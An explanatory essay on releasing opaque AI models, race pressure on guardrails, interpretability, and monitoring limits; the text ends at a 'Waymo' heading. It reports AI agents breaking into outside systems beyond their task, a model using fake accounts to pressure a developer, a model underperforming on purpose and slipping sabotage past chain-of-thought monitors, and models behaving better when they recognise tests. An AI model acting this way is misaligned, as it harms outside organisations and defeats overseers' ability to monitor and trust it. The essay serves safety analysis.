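# Releasing AI Systems Their Developers Do Not Fully Understand, and Whether a Race Weakens Guardrails

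## The question and its terms

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems release them to the public while saying openly that they cannot fully explain how the systems work. This has led to two disputes. The first is whether such releases are justified, and if so under what conditions. The second is whether competition to lead the field weakens the safety measures that companies rely on in place of full understanding. Both disputes mainly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

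Scott Pelley put the question to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, in an interview broadcast on the CBS programme 60 Minutes on 16 April 2023. Two months earlier Microsoft had linked its search engine to a chatbot, and Google had since released its own, Bard. Pichai said that people in the field call such a system a black box because they cannot quite tell why it gave one answer or got another wrong. Pelley remarked that Google did not fully understand how the system worked, "and yet, you've turned it loose on society?" Pichai answered, according to the CBS News transcript *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

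That comparison alone gives no reason to release anything. Pichai had offered more practical reasons earlier in the interview. Google had launched Bard as a limited experiment and was holding back more advanced versions for further testing. It wanted feedback from users to build stronger safety layers before deploying more capable models. Bloomberg Law's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight* (2023) reported that, when asked what kept him up at night, Pichai spoke of the urgency to deploy the technology well and of how harmful it could be "if deployed wrongly".

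Some critics doubted that all of this ignorance was unavoidable. The programme had described a Google model that picked up Bengali without being trained to. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher, replied that the model had most likely trained on Bengali text, and that Google was choosing not to know the full scope of its own training data. AIwire (2023) reported that she suspected the company did not understand the system and had an incentive not to. A company has a much weaker excuse for not knowing what it has not bothered to find out than for not knowing what nobody can yet find out.

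More than three years later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a broader admission in a post previewing the company's next model. "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this," he wrote on 1 September 2026. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026) quotes him as adding that caution was warranted and that it was more important than ever for capabilities and safeguards to advance together. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

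Pichai was talking about how a system produces its answers, and Altman about the effects such systems will have on the world. People can understand how a technology works without understanding its effects, as engineers understood the petrol engine long before anyone understood what cars would do to cities. With AI, the two are linked, because a developer that cannot explain a model's behaviour has to forecast its effects from the behaviour it has happened to observe.

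### How developers train a model

A programmer who writes ordinary software decides in advance what it will do. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. When the app malfunctions, an engineer can search the code for the instruction at fault.

Developers train a language model instead of writing it this way. They start with a neural network, a large web of connected units that each do a simple calculation. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. At the start the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict what comes next. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave Pelley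 the example of "peanut butter and", which "jelly" usually follows. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm compares them with the real text, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this process covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

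A second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into a product. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. The reward mostly depends on the output, so training strengthens whatever internal method produces high-scoring outputs, even one the developers would not have chosen or thought of.

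Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers can read every number and log every calculation, but they have no design to consult, because no person decided what any particular weight should do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, compared the process to growing something.

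Asking a model how it works is a poor substitute for having a design. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps a Claude model used to add 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers guess that it learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

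A system is opaque if its makers can observe what it does but cannot fully explain why. The addition study shows that interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, can still recover some of the mechanism.

### Forms of release

"Release" covers several different acts. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and argues that more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and harder for anyone to control. For a system that its developer does not fully understand, it is most useful to rank the options by how much the developer can take back if something goes wrong.

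| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff and automated systems inside the company | Access, at any time and without cutting off a customer |
| Limited or staged release | Selected users, or groups that grow over time | Access for a small number of people; it can also cancel the next stage |
| Hosted service | Anyone with an account on a website or app | Access for everyone; it can also change filters or block single users, but cannot recall answers already given |
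| Programming interface (API) | Outside developers who build the model into their own products | The same, though a shutdown also disables those products |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the numerical parameters | Almost nothing; websites can delete their copies, but other copies remain |

The developer's control drops most steeply at the last row. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that while a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can update its filters, watch how people use it, revoke access or shut it down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

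Solaiman describes how several earlier models were released. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms between stages. In 2022 Meta took down a public demo of its Galactica model within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation. The same year Stability AI began with a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman judged that substantial research between stages takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the model would reach paying ChatGPT users and the API over about a week. That schedule leaves little time for such research after the first users have access.

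The table needs two qualifications. First, withdrawing a model does not undo what it did, and this holds even before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a coding benchmark broke into the systems of an outside firm, Hugging Face. Second, a hosted model's capabilities can be copied without its weights. A rival can train a cheaper model on its outputs, a technique called distillation, and shutting down the original does not reverse that. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, although the *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

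### Guardrails and how they weaken

A guardrail is any test, limit, monitor, rule or promise meant to stop a model from causing harm, or to stop its release if it might. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes examples of most kinds from the launch of Astra. The company tested the model's alignment, meaning how well it keeps to the aims its developers intended, and this test could block even internal use. It limited usage by training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. It monitored the released model by running automated checks for misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy for managing severe risks, is a written promise. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The *International AI Safety Report* counted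 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

Companies set most of these guardrails for themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that when Astra came out, the United States had only voluntary review before release and Europe had no pre-release check.

A guardrail can weaken in three ways. Suppose a company's policy requires two weeks of safety testing before each release. The company can lower the guardrail by rewriting the policy to require one week. It can skip the guardrail by releasing a model after four days without changing the policy. Or its models can outgrow the guardrail by becoming so good at recognising tests that the full two weeks of testing no longer reveals much, even though the company has neither changed nor broken its policy.

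Astra shows early signs of outgrowing a guardrail. OpenAI relies partly on chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI reports that this worked less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past them. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but the weaker monitoring affects how far that result can be trusted. A few days after the launch, OpenAI expanded on this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish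 reliability across settings.

Each kind of weakening requires different evidence. Anyone can spot a lowered guardrail by comparing two versions of a policy. A skipped guardrail usually becomes known only if an insider discloses it or the company's records contradict its promises. Detecting an outgrown guardrail requires testing it again with each new model. The kinds also differ in how they relate to competition. A company with no rivals could still build a model that outgrew its monitors. Competition contributes to this kind of weakening if it makes models improve faster than anyone can repair the guardrails.

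### The two arguments

The case against releasing opaque systems runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do.
2. A developer that cannot explain a model's behaviour cannot reliably predict what harm the model will do once released.
3. Some of that harm could be severe, and much of it would fall on people who had no part in the decision.
4. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk unless something other than understanding keeps it acceptably low.
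5. So releasing an opaque system is unjustified unless guardrails, or something else that does their work, keep the risk acceptably low.

Developers accept the opening premise. The claim that they cannot predict a system because they cannot explain it is much more open to dispute, since long experience with the system might support good predictions without any theory of how it works. The argument also has a stricter version without the exception, in which nothing can substitute for understanding when the possible harm is grave enough.

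The case that a race weakens guardrails starts from incentives.

1. Being first or ahead in AI brings a gain that falls sharply for those behind.
2. Guardrails cost time, money or usefulness.
3. So a developer that spends less on guardrails than its rivals can gain ground on them.
4. Nothing outside the companies compels them all to keep their guardrails equally strong.
5. So competition pushes developers to lower or skip guardrails, and to build models faster than guardrails can keep up.

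Altman's statements support both sides of this question. In July 2025 he described the field as an intense race and argued that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 he told Axios (2026) that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace from then on. OpenAI had slowed its most advanced training after the Hugging Face break-in to strengthen security, but one company's response to a public embarrassment does not settle how companies behave when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The conclusion also does not follow directly from the premises, because an unsafe product can lose a company customers or expose it to lawsuits, and for some guardrails those losses may exceed the cost of keeping them.

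The two arguments are connected through guardrails. People who defend releasing opaque systems seldom claim to understand them. They point instead to guardrails, as Pichai did when he spoke of a limited launch, versions held back for testing and safety layers still to come. Competition undermines this defence if it weakens the guardrails so much that they no longer provide enough protection for the current model. A release that was acceptable under one year's safeguards may therefore not be acceptable under the next year's, though a guardrail that was stricter than necessary can be loosened without harm. The defence is weakest for open weights, because the developer can no longer monitor or limit use once the model is downloaded and has to rely on earlier testing and training.

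## What developers know and do not know about their models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei called developers' ignorance of how their own models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He argued that because of this ignorance, developers cannot meaningfully predict whether a model will take harmful actions that nobody intended. They also can find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only by trial and error. Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would very probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power before a model did any damage. He expected interpretability to reach that point within 5 to 10 years, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

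Developers' lack of understanding consists of four problems, which the essay mostly treats as one. Developers have made uneven progress on them, and a good answer to one could leave the others open. For example, after agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, an investigator could ask what steps inside the model led from its instructions to the attack, which is a question about how the model computes an answer. She could ask what level of defenses the agents were able to overcome, which is a question about what the model can do. She might also want to know whether the same model would attack someone else if a customer gave it a different task, and what in its training had made it willing to attack.

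### How a model computes an answer

Researchers first tried to explain networks by studying individual neurons, the connected units that make up a network. This worked fairly well in image models, where they found, for example, a neuron that detected cars based partly on the wheels underneath. But Amodei recounts that most neurons in language models seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. The usual explanation was that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts, which is called superposition.

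Anthropic and others worked around this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons, known as features, that each match one recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers could also trace how features activate one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". But in 2025 a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic, while models were already reasoning over thousands.

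Research in 2026 suggests that neurons are less tangled than they looked. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, meaning that only a small share of them matter at any moment. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

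Cammarata thinks that much of the apparent jumble in what neurons detect comes from how they develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it had two unrelated functions. Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function.

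A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons do to the rest of the network. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, that depends on the text. The network multiplies this number by a fixed list of numbers belonging to the neuron and adds the result to a running total that later layers read:

new total = old total + (activation × the neuron's fixed output)

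Because the output list never changes, researchers can ask what it pushes the model towards. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The output in both cases is the name John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

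Researchers can even make some predictions at this level. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in another open model. Given only the description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The test used random text for comparison, which made it easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects.

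This is still a long way from predicting what a model will do. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that only a small share needs explaining. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest needs about 286,000. To forecast behaviour from descriptions of neurons, a researcher would have to combine that many descriptions for every token. The result does not contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job, which the group has yet to test. An agent's behaviour also depends on what it finds as it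 works, such as an unlocked server nobody knew about.

All of these neuron studies used models with open weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell how well the methods work on the leading companies' private designs, but expects at least some of the methods to carry over.

Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of its models fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. He explains that models have misbehaved in serious ways and the company needs tools to investigate them now. Partial understanding can already help with this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*,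 found that individual neurons could detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

### What a model can do

Developers know much more about their models' abilities, because they can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. A model that solves a problem can solve problems of that kind, but one that fails might have done better with a clearer prompt or more time, or might have underperformed on purpose. To establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, testers need tasks that it fails even when they have given it every chance to succeed.

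They are running out of such tasks. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its capabilities from the results. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have also saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

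Developers can therefore be unsure whether a model has crossed a line in their own safety policies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive access to private data, covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

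Developers also cannot easily remove an ability they do not want. Some have tried "unlearning", extra training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested such a model only by asking it questions could conclude that an ability was gone when it was still there.

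AI abilities are uneven, which makes it harder for developers to know what their models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that training improves skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are not. In *An Alien Mind*, he adds that a model can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, if it surpasses enough of them. A score on one kind of task may reveal little about a model's other abilities.

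### Why training produced a behaviour

Developers usually cannot say which part of a model's training caused a particular behaviour. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says the results get harder to interpret as models improve.

Researchers do better when somebody has planted the behaviour they are investigating. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to identify the flaw. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Shone and Dunlap compared models neuron by neuron before and after a small amount of extra training, and could find the neurons behind a hidden behaviour the training had added.

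Both cases are easier than the problem developers face, because the teams knew there was something to find, and Shone and Dunlap had a clean copy of each model for comparison. Developers have no clean copy after a full training run, and an unwanted tendency could come from any of a vast number of examples or from several together. In practice, developers mostly look for causes after something has gone wrong. Lindsey lists this sort of investigation among his team's current priorities.

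### How a model will behave in new situations

For decisions about release, the most important gap in developers' knowledge is how to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen. This behaviour depends on generalisation, the way a model extends what it learned to new cases. A good theory of generalisation would let a developer predict from the training process what a model would do in a new situation. "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization," Pachocki writes, and he doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

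Suppose a developer rewards a model for solving programming problems and penalises it whenever an automatic checker catches it cheating. The model could learn not to cheat, or it could learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that the checker catches. Both earn the same score in training, so the developer cannot tell from the score which one the model has learned. The difference appears only on tasks with a weaker checker or none.

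Pachocki gives several reasons to expect more surprises of this kind. AI comes from a process very different from the one that produced human minds, so developers cannot assume that it will extend a moral principle as a person would. As models become more capable, people use them in settings less like their training. The world is also changing, and a model trained today has to cope with large numbers of other AI agents.

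He then describes the two main ways that companies train models to behave well, and the weakness of each. One is to have a grader, usually another AI, score the model's actions against a written set of principles during reinforcement learning. This can work very well on average, but it depends on whether training covered the right situations. Pachocki gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of bounds and went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

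The other approach builds on what a model has absorbed from human writing, for instance by training it on texts that encourage good character. Pachocki writes that if developers later train such a model hard enough towards difficult goals, it can learn motivated reasoning, in which it keeps producing well-meaning thoughts but bends them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He suspects this happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

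Pachocki reports progress with GPT-6 Astra, but without a theory, developers have to observe whether any improvement carries over to new situations. He says the ability to check alignment methods is now arguably even more important than the methods themselves. The two main ways to check, reading a model's reasoning and testing its behaviour, are both becoming less reliable.

### Reading the reasoning

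OpenAI has bet mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out. Much of a modern model's ability depends on writing out this reasoning. If developers reward only the final result, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. OpenAI has hidden the reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train it to look presentable.

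Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the line between what they train and what they leave alone is getting blurred.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
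- Better pre-training has made models much more capable without any written reasoning, so more of the work can happen where a monitor has nothing to read.

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, had warned a year earlier that training pressure and a move towards unwritten reasoning could close off this kind of monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) also notes, as a reason for optimism, that models struggled to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. After OpenAI's sabotage tests on Astra, it is no longer safe to assume that models will struggle to do this.

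The decline extends beyond one company. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He and Pachocki both see monitors that read a model's internal activations directly as a possible remedy. This is a more modest role for interpretability than Amodei first imagined, because such a monitor only has to recognise certain warning signs, not explain the whole model.

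### When a model recognises a test

A behavioural test puts a model in a realistic situation, perhaps with a chance to cheat or to deceive its user, and records what it does. The result is useful only if the model would do the same outside the test, and a model that can recognise tests may behave differently in them.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, and evaluators test it in 100 separate scenarios. If it behaves in the scenarios as it does in real use, the chance that it never misbehaves in them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a clean result would be strong evidence that its real rate of misbehaviour is below 5%. Now suppose it recognises nine in ten of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in the scenarios falls to 0.5%, and the chance of a clean result rises to about 61%, so the evaluators could conclude very little from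 one.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers then identified a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%, which showed that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is not a clean measurement of how the model behaved in real use either, because the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and may have disturbed other things.

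More recent models appear to be more affected by evaluation awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge score each one. In 43% of them, the internal evidence suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected these numbers from Anthropic's documentation and complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This omission is serious because nobody can correct the test results without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

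A model may also behave worse if it believes that nothing is real, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left it connected. Developers can also find it hard to learn what a model has already done. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. The company later searched about 481 million and found no others as bad.

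Experts with access to the same model can disagree about why its behaviour has improved. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they were better at recognising tests. The test scores are consistent with both explanations, which have opposite implications for release.

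### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Despite these gaps, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a safety case on misalignment, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. As evidence, it cited experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

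The argument depends heavily on that last claim. If such misalignment existed undetected, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grew. It raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low".

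METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

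The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning also gives cause to doubt that the same conclusion will hold for long, because it relies on the model's limited capability. Limited capability is a good reason to think a model safe, whatever its hidden tendencies, but that reason gets weaker with each more capable model. Since the hardest available tests no longer show where a model's abilities end, developers may find it hard to tell when the reason has stopped applying.

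### Explaining a model and bounding its behaviour

METR's reviewers judged the risk without an explanation of how the models work. This is unsurprising, because people can bound a system's behaviour (give a well-supported limit on what it will do or how often) without knowing its mechanism.

An evaluator can set an upper bound on a system's failure rate from observed use alone, without knowing how the system works internally. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, so after 3,000 uses without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that future uses resemble those already observed and that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Rare disasters require far more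 trials, since a bound of one in a million would take about three million without a failure.

Physical limits can also bound what a model does. A model with no connection to the outside world cannot attack a distant server, however it reasons, though Anthropic's four incidents show that someone has to check that the connection is off. Knowing how a system works does not guarantee a bound on its behavior. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, fit in a few lines, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

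For many ordinary uses, developers can reliably predict the harm a model will do even if they cannot explain how it works. A company that has watched a model summarise millions of documents can estimate quite well how often it will make a mistake in the next million. Opponents of releasing opaque systems argue that developers who cannot explain their models cannot make such predictions. This is much more plausible for agents that work for long periods in unfamiliar settings, where the harm could be rare and severe and the model may be able to tell a test from real use. Developers can neither explain these agents nor put a limit on the harm they might do, and release is dangerous because that limit is missing.

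## Whether a thing must be understood before it is used

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still cannot fully explain how these drugs make a person unconscious. People who defend releasing opaque AI systems often point to this history. They argue that if medicine can safely use treatments nobody can explain, good test results should be enough to justify releasing an AI system too.

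Drug regulators use clinical trials to predict the harm a drug will do, sometimes with very little idea of how it works. This counts against the premise that developers must be able to explain a model's behaviour to reliably predict the harm it will do. Whether AI developers can predict harm in the same way depends on how closely an AI system resembles a drug.

### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made the medical argument in 2019, writing about AI systems that diagnose illnesses or predict how patients will fare. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) disagrees with London but summarises his view: patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows how it works. Many researchers believe that the most accurate AI systems tend to be the hardest to explain. If an explainable system detects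 90 of every 100 tumours and an opaque one detects 95, a hospital that insists on explanations misses five more tumours in every hundred. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless something makes up for the lost accuracy.

Explanations can also be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers had reasons to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer and dying at a higher rate. In both cases, trial results were a better guide for doctors than a plausible theory, even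 if the doctors could not explain the results.

London added the condition that regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. In a well-known example of why this matters, a neural network trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network would have passed an accuracy test on those records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could have withheld the care that was keeping asthmatic patients alive. London answers that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. That seems right, but somebody has to notice that the question has changed, which is easier for people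 who can see what the system relies on.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general theory of why people can trust opaque systems, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if she cannot follow the process. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

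- Its developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results reflect real features of the problem and do not depend on some quirk of the model.
- It, or the methods behind it, have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts in the field have judged it and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can get rid of opacity. Developers can build a second program to explain the first, for example by showing which features of a mole led to a diagnosis of skin cancer. But a doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. One reply is that researchers can test explanations too, by using them to predict what a model will do, or by changing the part of the model they identify and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected.

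Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. They give the example of a system that predicts which premature babies will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor might give a high-risk baby antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and nobody can tell from the prediction alone which doctor is right. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to stay involved in each decision.

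Critics have raised two main objections. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that a system reliable at one time and place can be unreliable at another. They imagine a system that learns to expect severe cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the system may go on recommending surgery that is no longer necessary, and doctors will struggle to notice, because a patient who has an unnecessary operation looks like a patient whom the operation saved. Hatherley and colleagues object that accurate diagnoses do not always make patients healthier. Doctors may ignore a system they do not understand, or misread its results, so a less accurate system they can interpret might help patients more.

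Better tests can meet both objections, so neither shows that people must understand a system before they use it. A hospital can compare the health of patients whose doctors have the system with that of patients whose doctors do not, and repeat the comparison every few years. The objections do show that a single accuracy test before release is not enough, even for a system with one narrow job.

### Trust in other people

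Pichai's remark that nobody fully understands the human mind either is a second analogy that also appears in the medical debate. Hatherley and colleagues quote researchers who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Claude did something similar when it worked out a sum one way and then described the schoolbook method. If a doctor's account of her own reasoning is unreliable, it may seem unfair to demand a better one from a machine.

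But people rarely trust a stranger based on test results alone. An airline passenger knows a good deal about the pilot without looking inside her brain. The pilot wants to live, has ordinary human senses and fears, and would lose her licence if she flew drunk. People cannot assume any of this about a new AI model.

Institutions also limit the damage any one person can do. Many banks require two employees to approve a large payment, because a manager cannot tell from an interview who might steal. Auditors make surprise visits because people behave better when they know someone is watching. The analogy with human minds therefore supports treating an opaque system like a new employee, with limited authority at first and more as its record grows. The two cases also differ in scale, since a bad doctor can see only so many patients in a day, but a company can run millions of copies of one model,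 all with the same flaws.

### Waymo's driving record

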